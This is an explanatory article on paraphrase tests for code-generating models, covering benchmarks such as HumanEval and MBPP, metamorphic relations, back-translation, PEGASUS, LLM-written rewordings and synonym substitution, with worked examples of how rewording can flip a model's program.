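# Paraphrase tests for code-generating models: back-translation, learned paraphrasers and what they show

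## What is a paraphrase test for a code-generating model?

A paraphrase test measures how much the output of a code-generating language model depends on how the task is worded. The tester rewords the description of a small programming job so that it still asks for the same program, gives both versions to the model and compares the results. The model passes if the two programs behave alike. If one works and the other fails, the wording is the likely cause, but the tester still has to rule out the possibility that the rewording changed the task or that the model's answers vary even when the request is identical.

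### From a description to a judged program

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get a Python function from it, the tester usually supplies a signature, which is a line with the function's name and arguments, and a docstring under it. The docstring, where programmers explain what a function does, describes the task in plain English and often includes a few example calls with their results. For example, one prompt consists of the signature `incr_list(l: list)`, the sentence "Return list with elements incremented by 1" and two example calls, the first of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The model then writes the body of the function, in this case a single line.

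The example comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure OpenAI's Codex, the model family behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They let the model write until it started something new, such as another function or a class, and cut the text off there. Chat models get the same prompt, preceded by a request in ordinary language. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) put a one-line question asking for Python code before each HumanEval prompt they gave GPT-4.

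Unit tests check whether the program is right. Each test calls the function with a given input and compares the result with the expected one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task, and a program has to pass them all. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution would be easier but less reliable, because many differently written programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, which measures textual overlap with the reference.

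The other benchmark that recurs in this literature is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers at Google write 974 short tasks, each with a description (usually one sentence), a solution and three tests. The instructions called for descriptions concrete enough that a person could code from them without asking questions. Some were too vague, such as one that asked for the number of squares in a rectangle. The researchers therefore checked part of the collection by hand, editing some tasks and discarding others, and kept 426 by their own count. *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, the dataset's card on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists 427 tasks in the downloadable version of this subset.

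Scores on both benchmarks usually take the form of pass@1, the share of tasks for which one generated program passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per task, counted the c correct ones and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. For k = 1 the expression shrinks to c/n, so a task with 50 correct programs out of 200 contributes 0.25. Many later studies generate only one program per task, with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) is an example. Each task then counts as 0 or 1, which suits paraphrase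 tests well, because a flip (a task that goes from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, when only the wording changes) is then easy to see.

Two weaknesses of these benchmarks affect any paraphrase test that uses them. Seven or eight tests cannot cover every input, so a faulty program may pass. For this reason HumanEval+, an extended version used in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, adds roughly 764 test cases per task. The tasks have also become easy. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with a single attempt in 2021, whereas *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes both HumanEval and MBPP as relatively easy by the standards of 2025. When a model already solves nearly every task in its original wording, rewording the tasks can lower its score much more than it can raise it.

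### The relation between two wordings

The logic of the test is older than language models. Software testers often lack an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking how outputs relate to one another. Suppose a program finds the shortest path between two points, a and c, in a large network whose links run both ways. It is hard to confirm that a reported distance of 34 is the minimum. But the shortest distance from a to c must equal that from c to a, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

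A property of this kind is a metamorphic relation: a condition on several inputs and their outputs that any correct system must meet. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, call the starting input the source and the input derived from it the follow-up. For a code-generating model M the source is a task description d, the follow-up is a paraphrase d′, and the relation reads:

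if d and d′ ask for the same program, then M(d) and M(d′) should behave alike.

Wang and Zhu state it in nearly these terms and illustrate it with a HumanEval task, `rolling_max`. In the original description, the program must produce a list of the "rolling maximum element" found up to each moment in a sequence. One paraphrase replaces this with the highest integer present up to each point, and another with the highest number encountered so far. Only this sentence changes. The tester keeps the signature fixed in order to run all the resulting programs on the same inputs, and keeps the example calls fixed because changing them would change the task.

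Studies differ in what they mean by "behave alike". The strictest requirement is identical text, where the model must write the same code, character for character or token for token. Hardly any users need that, since a loop and a one-line expression that both add one to every element are equally good answers to `incr_list`. A more sensible requirement is identical behaviour, or functional equivalence, where the two programs must return the same outputs for all valid inputs. In practice, testers check only a finite number of inputs. The weakest requirement is equal correctness, where both programs must pass the unit tests or both must fail, even if they fail in entirely different ways.

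When a model writes programs that behave differently for two wordings of the same description, this proves that at least one program is wrong only if the description determines the result for every valid input. For example, a description might ask for the distinct elements of a list without specifying their order. One program could return them sorted and another in order of first appearance, and both would be correct. Matching behaviour doesn't prove that the programs are correct, since the model may make the same mistake under both wordings. Studies that report only how often the code changed, without running it, are therefore hard to interpret. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot on Java methods and measured separately how often a reworded description led to different code and whether the code passed the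 project's tests.

In the shortest-path case, the distance is provably the same in both directions, but here someone has to judge whether two English sentences describe the same program, and that judgement can be mistaken. The possibility of error affects everything built on this relation.

### A reworded task, worked through

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for the robustness of code-generating models, opens with a small example. The function `test_distinct` receives a list of numbers. Its description tells the model to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not", where "are not" is evidently a slip for "or not". Three example calls follow, on the lists `[1, 5, 7, 9]`, `[2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]` and `[1, 2, 3]`. They should return True, False and True, since only the second list contains a number twice.

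InCoder-6B, an open model of that year with about six billion parameters, completed the function correctly:

`return len(set(data)) == len(data)`

In Python, `set(data)` keeps one copy of each value, so if the set is as long as the list, all the numbers differ.

The researchers then produced a paraphrase by back-translation, which means translating the description into another language and back into English. The new version told the model to "see if all numbers differ from each other". This time InCoder-6B wrote:

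`return len(set(data)) != len(data)`

The one-character change makes the function return the opposite of the right answer for every list. For `[1, 5, 7, 9]`, both lengths are 4, so the "not equal" comparison gives False.

The paraphrase left the example calls in the prompt unchanged. The first shows True for `[1, 5, 7, 9]`, so the second program contradicts an example a line or two above it, where a person unsure what the sentence meant could have checked. The paraphrase was also no harder to read, since it is shorter than the original and free of its grammatical slip. Chance in sampling is an unlikely explanation because Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding. The remaining explanation is that the wording of the sentence led the model to choose one operator or the other. The case is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers picked it as an illustration and InCoder-6B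 solved only about a fifth of the MBPP tasks in their original wording.

### Why one wording is not enough

Mastropaolo and colleagues illustrate the worry for users with two developers who want the same function and each describe it in their own words. The developers should get different code if their descriptions differ in meaning. But if the descriptions mean the same thing and one developer gets a working function while the other gets a broken one, the quality of the tool depends on a choice of words that neither had reason to think about.

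A related problem is that the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP contain only one description per task, so a score reflects performance on those particular wordings. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores can depend on wording, though it tested mathematics and knowledge questions rather than code. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 38.2% correctly under every rewording tried, and 99.2% under at least one.

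That gap is larger than an ordinary user would see. The researchers kept an average of about 20 rewordings per problem across their benchmarks, and each one is another chance to fail, so the lower figure falls as more are added. Their rewordings also went well beyond strict paraphrase. Some recast a problem for an artist or a chef, and others broke it into a series of questions. A language model checked that each version kept the same answer, but the researchers did not measure how well its judgments agree with people's. Still, rewording changed results in both directions, so a score from a single wording can hide successes as well as failures.

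### What does not count as a paraphrase

Results of paraphrase tests often appear alongside those of several other experiments that change a code-generating model's input and observe its output. One way to distinguish these experiments is to consider the set of all programs that would satisfy a description. A rewording is semantics-preserving if it leaves that set unchanged.

Removing a requirement from a description enlarges the set of programs that satisfy it, a contradiction leaves no such program, and an ambiguity leaves unclear which set is meant. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of HumanEval and MBPP descriptions, which five researchers then reviewed. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was removed, the generated function expected the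 area of the base as an input, which was a reasonable reading of the remaining text but useless for the original purpose. Across such defects, pass@1 fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. This drop reflects missing and conflicting information, because the unit tests still enforced requirements that the model had never clearly received. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) studies similar defects in ten models, and *More Than a Score* (2025) varies the amount of detail in a prompt step by step.

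Improving a description can also take it outside the definition. On 100 MBPP tasks with both original and hand-edited versions, Austin and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved rose from 63% to 79% after editing. But the editors had also removed ambiguities, standardised signatures and made sure that the tests matched the text, so the result doesn't show that wording alone caused the gain.

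In practice, the line between a paraphrase and a different task is not always clear. Another prism variant in Larbi and colleagues uses the phrase "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model responded with a function for the area of a triangle. Some readers would call this variant a clumsy paraphrase, and others a different, vaguer task.

A typo such as "ar leasy 4 characters long" leaves the intended meaning of a description unchanged, but it tests tolerance of misspelling rather than of different wording. ReCode groups back-translation, typos, random capitals and synonym replacement as changes to the docstring. Its combined docstring score counts a task as solved only if the model solves it under all of these changes, so the score does not measure paraphrase alone.

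The literature on edits to code is larger. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers, most of which transform programs by renaming variables, inserting statements that never run or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The rules of the programming language can establish that such an edit preserves behaviour, which they can't do for a rewording in English. Renaming a function in the prompt is also an edit to code, though it looks trivial. In another of the ReCode examples, CodeGen-16B-mono failed a task after `remove_lowercase` became `removeLowercase`, even though the description stayed the same.

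Finally, an adversarial search uses the model's own responses to look for a wording that makes it fail. A successful search shows that such a wording exists, but gives little indication of how often people would use one. Wang and colleagues left such attacks out because it is hard to keep the resulting text natural, and generated their variants at random instead. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, also distinguish attacks from the natural variation of everyday use, which they call operational. Their method does look for failures, but it tests the variants of a description in order of their distance from the original, starting with the nearest, until the model produces a program that is no longer functionally equivalent to its first one. The average distance at which this happens indicates how large a change in wording the model tolerates.

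## How does back-translation produce a paraphrase, and why use another language?

Back-translation uses one translator to put English text into another language, called the pivot language, and a second to translate the result back into English. The second translator works only from the pivot-language text, so some of its English wording differs from the original. Wang and colleagues used back-translation to produce the rewording that misled InCoder-6B on `test_distinct`. The idea predates neural translation, and its earliest form, which worked on short phrases, shows most clearly where the new wording comes from and why it is sometimes wrong.

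### Phrases that share a translation

Before 2005, researchers extracted English paraphrases mainly from pairs of English texts with the same content, such as two translations of one French novel. Such pairs are scarce, but texts that exist in two languages are plentiful. In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) therefore used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which gave them about a million matched German and English sentences. A program aligned each English phrase with its German translation. It aligned "unter Kontrolle" with "under control" in one sentence and with "in check" in another, about keeping costs in check. Because the two English phrases share a translation, each is a candidate paraphrase of the other.

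Most phrases have several translations and each of those has several translations back, so the candidates need a ranking. Bannard and Callison-Burch ranked them by

p(e2|e1) = Σ_f p(f|e1) · p(e2|f)

Here e1 is the original English phrase, e2 is a candidate paraphrase, and f is a foreign phrase. p(f|e1) is the probability that e1 translates as f, and p(e2|f) is the probability that f translates back as e2. Their product is the probability of getting from e1 to e2 through f, and the sum adds these products for every f. Both probabilities come from counts in the corpus. If "löschen" lines up with an English phrase ten times, and that phrase is "delete" seven times, then p(delete|löschen) is 0.7.

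To apply the formula to an invented example, suppose that "remove" translates to "entfernen" with probability 0.6 and "löschen" with probability 0.4. "Entfernen" then translates back to "remove" (0.7), "take out" (0.2) or "delete" (0.1), and "löschen" to "delete" (0.7), "remove" (0.2) or "erase" (0.1).

| Candidate e2 | Via "entfernen" | Via "löschen" | p(e2 given "remove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
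| delete | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.34 |
| take out | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| erase | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.04 |

The most likely result of the round trip is the original word. Bannard and Callison-Burch excluded it by requiring e2 to differ from e1, which leaves "delete" as the best paraphrase.

They tested the method on 46 phrases by putting the top candidates into real sentences and asking two native speakers to judge the results. With hand-corrected alignments, 84.7% of the substitutions kept the meaning. With automatic alignments, 64.5% did, and fewer than half were both faithful and grammatical. Some errors arose because the sum over f combines translations of different senses. The candidates for "at work" included "at the workplace" but also "held" and "operate", which come from German translations of a different use of the phrase. When the researchers allowed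 only candidates that shared the German phrase in the matching German sentence, the share that kept the meaning rose from 64.5% to 70.4%.

### From phrases to whole sentences

A neural translator processes the whole sentence before producing any output, so it can use context to determine which sense of a phrase is meant. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017) extended pivoting to these systems in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*. Their simplest version translates an English sentence into one French sentence and back, which any existing pair of translators can do without further training.

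They also pointed out its weakness. The English result depends only on the French sentence, so whatever the French fails to express is lost. To address this, they kept many candidate translations and had the model weigh all of them when writing each English word. They then compared the model's paraphrase probabilities with human similarity ratings for about 26,000 pairs of words and short phrases. The probabilities matched the ratings better with 200 pivot translations than with one, for every combination of languages they tried. German and Czech together did best, with a rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.41 in earlier work with the phrase-based formula. This test measured how well the model scores existing pairs, which is easier than writing a new sentence. The paraphrase tests on code models use the simple version with a single pivot sentence.

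Neural translation also let researchers produce paraphrases in bulk. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, started with more than 50 million matched Czech and English sentences, many of them film subtitles. They translated each Czech sentence into English and paired the result with the original English sentence. One such pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good". They estimated from two experts' ratings of 500 pairs that about 30 million of the pairs were strong paraphrases. The collection became training data for models that paraphrase directly.

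Wieting and Gimpel also call this back-translation, although the machine translates in only one direction. *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) distinguishes the two procedures and calls the full loop round-trip translation. The difference affects the paraphrases a test can get. ParaNMT uses text that people had already translated between Czech and English, often loosely. One English line reads "so, what's half an hour?", and the machine translation of its Czech counterpart reads "half an hour won't kill you". A translator working from the first line alone is unlikely to arrive at the second. Much of the variety in such a corpus comes from human subtitlers translating freely, and a machine round trip lacks that freedom. It also has two chances to make a translation error instead of one.

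### What the second language contributes

A more direct approach would be to train a model on pairs of English paraphrases, but such pairs are scarce. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) note in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* that the existing collections mostly cover narrow domains, such as questions from the website Quora. Translation models learn from sentences that people have matched across languages because they mean the same thing, and huge quantities of this material already exist because it was produced for other purposes.

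Using another language also prevents the second translator from copying the original English, because its input is only the foreign sentence. In *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, Thompson and Post (2020) skipped the foreign sentence and used a single multilingual translation model to produce English from English. With the usual search for the most probable output, the model returned the input or something very close to it. To get paraphrases, they had to make the model less likely to reuse word sequences from the input.

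What the procedure preserves, strictly speaking, is translation and not meaning. Ormazabal and colleagues applied the pivot formula to whole sentences and rearranged it with Bayes' rule. In the notation used above, the result is

p(e2|e1) = p(e2) · Σ_f p(f|e1) · p(f|e2) / p(f)

The sum measures how far the two sentences share probable translations. A single shared translation can make it large, even if that translation is ambiguous. The paper's example is "He will go to school". This can be translated into Spanish without a pronoun, as "Irá a la escuela", which is an equally good translation of "She will go to school". The round trip may therefore change "he" to "she".

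The meaning of a task description seldom depends on pronouns, but it does depend on other small words, such as articles. Czech has no articles, so in a constructed example, "return the element that occurs twice" could be translated into Czech and come back as "return an element that occurs twice". The first wording implies that there is only one such element, while the second allows several and lets the program return any of them.

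### Why the text comes back almost unchanged

The other factor in the rearranged formula, p(e2), is the probability of the candidate sentence in general, regardless of the original. It favours plain, common phrasing. If the original description is already plain and common, it therefore has two advantages over other candidates, because it is probable in general and has exactly the same translations as itself. The phrase-based method had a rule that excluded the original, but a pair of ordinary translators has no such rule and can return the original unchanged.

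Translators make this worse because they are usually run to find the most probable output, often with beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial translations at each step and returns the one with the highest final score. In the invented example, the outward translator turns "remove" into "entfernen" and the return translator turns it back into "remove". Even if the tester forbids "remove", the result is "take out" rather than "delete", because most of the probability of "delete" comes through "löschen", which the outward translator has already discarded.

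When Mastropaolo and colleagues translated the descriptions of 892 Java methods into French and back, 100 came back unchanged. PEGASUS, a trained paraphraser, left only one of the same descriptions unchanged. When back-translation did change a description, it changed far fewer words than PEGASUS or the researchers' own rewording did. The researchers had expected this because translating back and forth rarely adds new words.

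Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, found the same with a much newer translator. Their benchmark tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them, and doesn't involve code. Back-translation is one of its eight ways of altering the texts. It left 5.51% of texts unchanged, compared with 0.75% across all eight alterations. A typical mild change turned "A man is singing and playing a guitar" into "A man sings and plays guitar". Frank and Afli describe back-translation as a near-identity anchor, a baseline for interpreting the stronger alterations.

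The sample that Wang and colleagues print for ReCode, taken from MBPP, is similar. The original prompt asks for a function that finds all words "which are at least 4 characters long in a string" and does so "by using regex" (a regular expression, which is a compact notation for text patterns). After translation into German and back, the request is to "find all words in a string at least 4 characters long using regex". The round trip only dropped three words and moved "in a string" forward, but the move created an ambiguity, because the length could now describe the string instead of the words. Few programmers would read it that way, particularly with example calls underneath, but it shows that a light edit isn't automatically safe.

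Back-translation is therefore a mild test. A model that gives consistent answers to back-translated prompts has handled rearranged clauses and the occasional synonym, but it may still fail when a second person describes the task in their own words. Back-translation's tendency to produce common phrasing can also improve a text, as it did when it removed the mistake from the `test_distinct` description.

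### Applying it to a programming task

A prompt for a code model mixes English with code, and only the English should go to the translator. The tester first cuts the descriptive sentences out of the docstring and leaves the signature and example calls in place.

Descriptions also contain names from the code, which need to be protected from translation. Suppose a function takes an argument called `items` and its description says "return the longest of items". If "items" becomes "Elemente" in German, it may well come back as "elements", a name that does not exist in the function. Wang and colleagues guard against such damage with a parser, a program that analyses the structure of code. It collects all function, variable and type names from the prompt and the reference solution, and the researchers' transformations must leave these words unchanged. They added this step after seeing their text-altering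 tools garble descriptions, such as one that mentioned a list called `a[][]`. One simple way to protect a name during translation is to replace it with a neutral placeholder and restore it afterwards.

The tester then translates the sentences into the other language and back, and puts the result into the docstring in place of the original. Finally, the tester compares the two versions to find texts that have not changed. Keeping these would make a model look more robust than it is, since an identical prompt doesn't test rewording. But discarding them leaves only the tasks whose descriptions changed in translation, which may not be typical of the whole set. Mastropaolo and colleagues discarded their 100 unchanged texts and continued with 792.

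The three studies filled in this outline differently:

| | Mastropaolo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Frank and Afli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the translator | First sentence of the comment above a Java method | Docstring sentences, with code names protected | Whole text (no code task) |
| Pivot language | French | German by default | Drawn at random; for English texts from Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic |
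| Translator | Translation service | Default of a text-alteration library, NL-Augmenter | Gemma-3-27B, a general language model, prompted once per direction |
| Randomness | One paraphrase per description | None, so one paraphrase per task | Only in the choice of language; three runs |

For random changes such as typos, ReCode makes five versions of every task and counts the task as solved only if the model solves all five. Its back-translation gives the same text each time, so there is only one version and the model has only one chance to fail. If a model's score drops less under back-translation than under typos, having only one version is part of the reason.

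### Which language, how many, and how much chance

None of the three studies gives a linguistic reason for its choice of pivot language, and the limited evidence suggests that the choice isn't critical among the larger European languages. *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017) generated paraphrases from Czech, French and German. Wieting and Gimpel, summing up that work, report little difference between the three languages and much larger differences between kinds of text. But that work judged the paraphrases as training data for a model of sentence similarity. Such training can tolerate a fair number of errors, whereas a test of a code model cannot, because a single wrong word in a paraphrase may make a correct program appear to fail.

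Translating through a more distant language may not reword a text more thoroughly. *Multilingual Whispers* (Federmann et al., 2019) compared translation by people and by machines with direct paraphrasing by experts and non-experts. It found neural translation to be a relatively robust source of paraphrases, especially through related languages, with variety comparable to that of expert paraphrases. This is a more favourable result on variety than the Copilot study's. The texts may explain the difference, since a one-sentence summary of a method is short and formulaic and leaves a translator few natural alternatives.

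Using several languages is an easy way to get more paraphrases per task. For phrases, it also improved quality somewhat. When Bannard and Callison-Burch added French, Spanish and Italian to German, the share of substitutions that were both faithful and grammatical rose from 48.9% to 55.0%. The share with the right meaning rose only from 64.5% to 65.4%, so the extra languages mainly helped with grammar.

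Back-translation can also use a chain of languages, such as English to German to Turkish and back to English. Each extra translation gives the wording another chance to change, but each translator works only from the previous output and cannot recover meaning that has already been lost. As an illustration, if each translation kept the meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent, an ordinary round trip would keep it about 90% of the time and a chain of three translations about 86%. The Copilot study, ReCode and HTEB all use a single pivot language, so they don't measure how a chain affects a task description.

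The tester can also keep the same languages and change how the translator picks its words. Ormazabal and colleagues compared beam search with sampling, which draws each word at random from the likely candidates, when translating back from French. They measured how much of the input's wording survived, on a scale where a plain copy scores 100. Beam search scored 51.1, sampling 41.4 and human paraphrases 18.1. Sampling therefore added some variety, but fidelity, measured by overlap with reference texts, fell from 18.8 to 15.8. This measure of fidelity is crude, since copying the input scored 23.0, higher than the 19.8 for human paraphrases. Still, one would expect fidelity to fall, because less probable words are more often wrong.

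Aji, Fatyanosa and colleagues (2022), in *ParaCotta*, get variety by selection instead. They generate several translations with beam search, keep the pair with the least wording in common, and report that the resulting pairs are still close in meaning. This method needs some care with task descriptions, because a mistranslation also has little wording in common with a correct translation and may therefore be selected.

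### Technical words with an everyday meaning

Programming has borrowed much of its vocabulary from ordinary English, and a translator may take a borrowed word in its ordinary sense. French programmers, for example, call a string a "chaîne de caractères", or "chaîne" for short, which is also the everyday word for a chain. In a constructed round trip, "reverse the string" becomes "inverser la chaîne" and returns as "reverse the chain". ReCode contains a documented case of the same swap without translation. A tool that replaces words with dictionary synonyms turned "string" into "chain" in the sentence about words of at least four characters. Protecting type names didn't prevent this, presumably because Python calls the type `str`, so the parser didn't put "string" on its list.

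A model can probably still interpret "chain" correctly from the example calls, and a human checker will spot the word immediately. Trouble is more likely when the wrong word is also a programming term. German programmers often call an array a "Feld", which also means "field". In another constructed case, "return the longest array" is translated into German as "gib das längste Feld zurück" and back into English as "return the longest field". The English is fluent, but in Java a field is a variable that belongs to a class, so the request no longer appears to be about an array.

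A glossary that fixes the translation of such terms would prevent many of these errors, and so might a language model given the whole function along with the sentence. The Copilot study used neither. The researchers read every changed description themselves and rejected about one in eight of the back-translations through French as no longer equivalent to the original.

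## How do trained paraphrasers, language models and word substitution reword a task?

Back-translation gives the tester little control over how much of a description changes, because the new wording is a by-product of translation. Other methods work on the English text directly. The tester can use a neural network trained to rewrite sentences, ask a general language model to reword the text, or swap single words. The tester can also keep the description as it is and add a sentence to it.

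### PEGASUS, a summariser retrained to paraphrase

The learned paraphraser in the Copilot study began as a system for summarising documents. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used an encoder-decoder, a network whose encoder reads the whole input and whose decoder uses the result to write the output token by token. Training a summariser normally takes many documents with good summaries, which are scarce. The researchers instead removed some sentences from each of many web pages and news articles, and trained the network to write them back.

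They chose the sentences by importance. For each sentence x_i in a document D they computed

s_i = ROUGE-1(x_i, D without x_i),

a score for how many single words the sentence shares with the rest of the document, and removed the highest scorers. Take an invented article: "A pipe burst on Monday. The burst pipe flooded the town library. The library will reopen in May." The middle sentence shares the most words with the others, so a marker takes its place and the network has to reconstruct it. This is closer to writing a summary than filling in a random gap would be, and it worked better than removing random or opening sentences when Zhang and colleagues compared the options on four summarisation datasets. For the final model, with 568 million parameters, they selected 45% of the sentences but left a fifth of those in place, so that the network also learned to copy.

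The second stage is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the intended job. For paraphrasing, the examples are pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The encoder reads one and the decoder learns to write the other. Mastropaolo and colleagues used a version that Arpit Rajauria had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. Rajauria's sample code, in *pegasus paraphrase*, runs a beam search that keeps ten candidates and returns all of them. For the input "The ultimate test of your knowledge is your capacity to convey it to another," one of the outputs is "The test of your knowledge is your ability to convey it."

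Nine of the ten outputs leave out "to another". The loss hardly matters in a proverb, but similar phrases, such as "in ascending order" and "without duplicates", are requirements in a task description. Such omissions are to be expected from a network trained mostly to condense text.

The same training can also teach a network to add things. In the invented article, only the removed sentence mentions a flood, so the network learns to supply one. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FactPEGASUS*, give the example of a document about a fire in Seattle. The sentence with the highest overlap is about a fire in Denver, and the network learns to write it although nothing in the remaining text supports it. They changed the selection to also require that a sentence pass an automatic check for consistency with the rest of the document, and they removed only one sentence per document. Before any fine-tuning,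 their summariser did better than PEGASUS on all three of their measures of factual accuracy. Fine-tuning on faithful sentence pairs should weaken the tendency further, but Wan and Bansal warn that a model picks up new errors if the fine-tuning examples contain them. Rajauria's model card does not list the pairs used to train the paraphraser.

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2023) give an example from HumanEval in *COCO* that combines both faults. The function receives an array of integers, `arr`, and must return the sum of their magnitudes multiplied by the product of their signs, where each sign is 1, −1 or 0. For `[2, -3]`, the magnitudes add up to 5 and the signs multiply to −1, so the answer is −5. In PEGASUS's version, the sum is "divided by the number in the array, represented by 1 or 0", which turns the multiplication into a division and drops the product of signs and the value −1. Back-translation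 through French kept the arithmetic but turned "empty arr" into "empty stop". Yan and colleagues attribute PEGASUS's errors to programming-specific words missing from its training data. That may explain many failures, but PEGASUS also changed "multiplied", which is an ordinary English word.

Length is another likely cause. Rajauria's sample code cuts the input off after 60 tokens, roughly 45 words, and limits the output to the same length. The Copilot study passed in one sentence at a time, which usually fits. A HumanEval description of several sentences may be too long, and the code drops any text past the limit before paraphrasing. Splitting the description into sentences avoids the cut, but the network then rewrites each sentence without the context that shows what "it" or "the result" refers to.

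### Instructing a language model

A general language model can reword a task without special training. The tester instructs it to change the wording but keep the requirements, and most of the work is making sure the new wording doesn't alter those requirements.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on reworded MBPP tasks. To produce the rewordings, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text of each of 427 tasks and asked for five paraphrases in a single reply. Every paraphrase had to keep the exact requirements, the level of technical detail and any function names. The five had to differ in sentence structure, vocabulary, formality and the order of information. The prompt also ruled out common faults, such as starting several versions with "Write a...", changing only a word or two,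 adding or removing a requirement, and making the task ambiguous.

Asking for all five versions in one request is a way to get varied wording. A language model's output depends on the text before it, including the versions it has just written, so it can make the next one different. With five separate requests, the earlier answers would not be in the model's input, and some of the answers might well be nearly identical.

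For a set of logic puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues applied a stricter rule: all names, values and numbers had to stay exactly as they were, so "Red" could not become "Crimson". Task descriptions need this rule too, and it should also cover the words around a number. In a constructed example, "numbers below 10" and "numbers up to 10" contain the same number, but programs written to follow them would give different results on any list that includes 10.

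A tester can also show the model the example calls or unit tests and require that the new wording still fit the function's input-output behaviour. The MBPP instruction contained only the description, so the model had to guess where a description was vague. For example, it might reasonably reword the task about the number of squares in a rectangle as "count the unit squares in a rectangle". The original doesn't specify which squares to count, so the new wording may not match the tests.

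Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using a procedure that also applies to code. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for one paraphrase per request and varied the instruction to get different wordings. Some requests included a structural tip drawn at random from a list of eight, such as reordering the clauses or switching between a statement and a question. Others named one of seven tones, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

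A few of the tips would be risky for programming tasks. One is to avoid repeating key nouns. If the second mention of "the list" becomes "the collection", a reader may wonder whether there are two objects. Another is to shorten the sentence slightly, which risks the losses seen with PEGASUS.

Faghih and colleagues then filtered the results. They first removed paraphrases that were too close to the original, using the overlap

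shared words / words in the shorter text,

which had to be below 0.8. The back-translated MBPP sentence about words of at least four characters shows what this does. It has 13 words and all of them occur in the original, so the overlap is 13/13 = 1 and the filter would reject it. The short rewording that misled InCoder-6B on `test_distinct` shares five of its eight words with the original. Its overlap is 0.63, and it would pass.

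Two checks of meaning followed. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions were interchangeable, and a smaller model trained on logical inference had to find that each question followed from the other. A weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was also one of the 13 models under test. If it misread a question when paraphrasing it, it may repeat the mistake when judging the result. For one dataset, the researchers repeated the filtering with GPT-5 as a second judge, which guards against this. But GPT-4.1-mini still wrote the paraphrases, and a model may do better on questions in its own phrasing, which would make it look steadier than it is.

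### Swapping single words

The simplest way to reword a task is to replace individual words with synonyms. A program picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a description and replaces some of them using WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms by sense. This keeps the original's grammar and length, and the tester can list words that the program must leave unchanged.

Common words have many senses, and a simple tool cannot determine which one a description uses. WordNet groups "string" with "chain" in the sense of a string of beads, which is probably how "chain" ended up in a ReCode description. A tool that identified the programming sense would have had to leave "string" unchanged, because programmers have no other everyday word for it.

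Embeddings supply candidates without a dictionary. A program learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from the words that surround it in a large body of text. The closeness of two words with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The tool replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours.

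The similarity between two word embeddings reflects how similar the words' contexts are, and opposites appear in very similar contexts. Both "hot" and "cold" fit the sentence "the water is ...", so standard embeddings place them close together, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. Task descriptions contain many such pairs, including "ascending" and "descending", "first" and "last", and "minimum" and "maximum". Replacing one word in a pair with the other leaves the sentence fluent but changes which program it describes.

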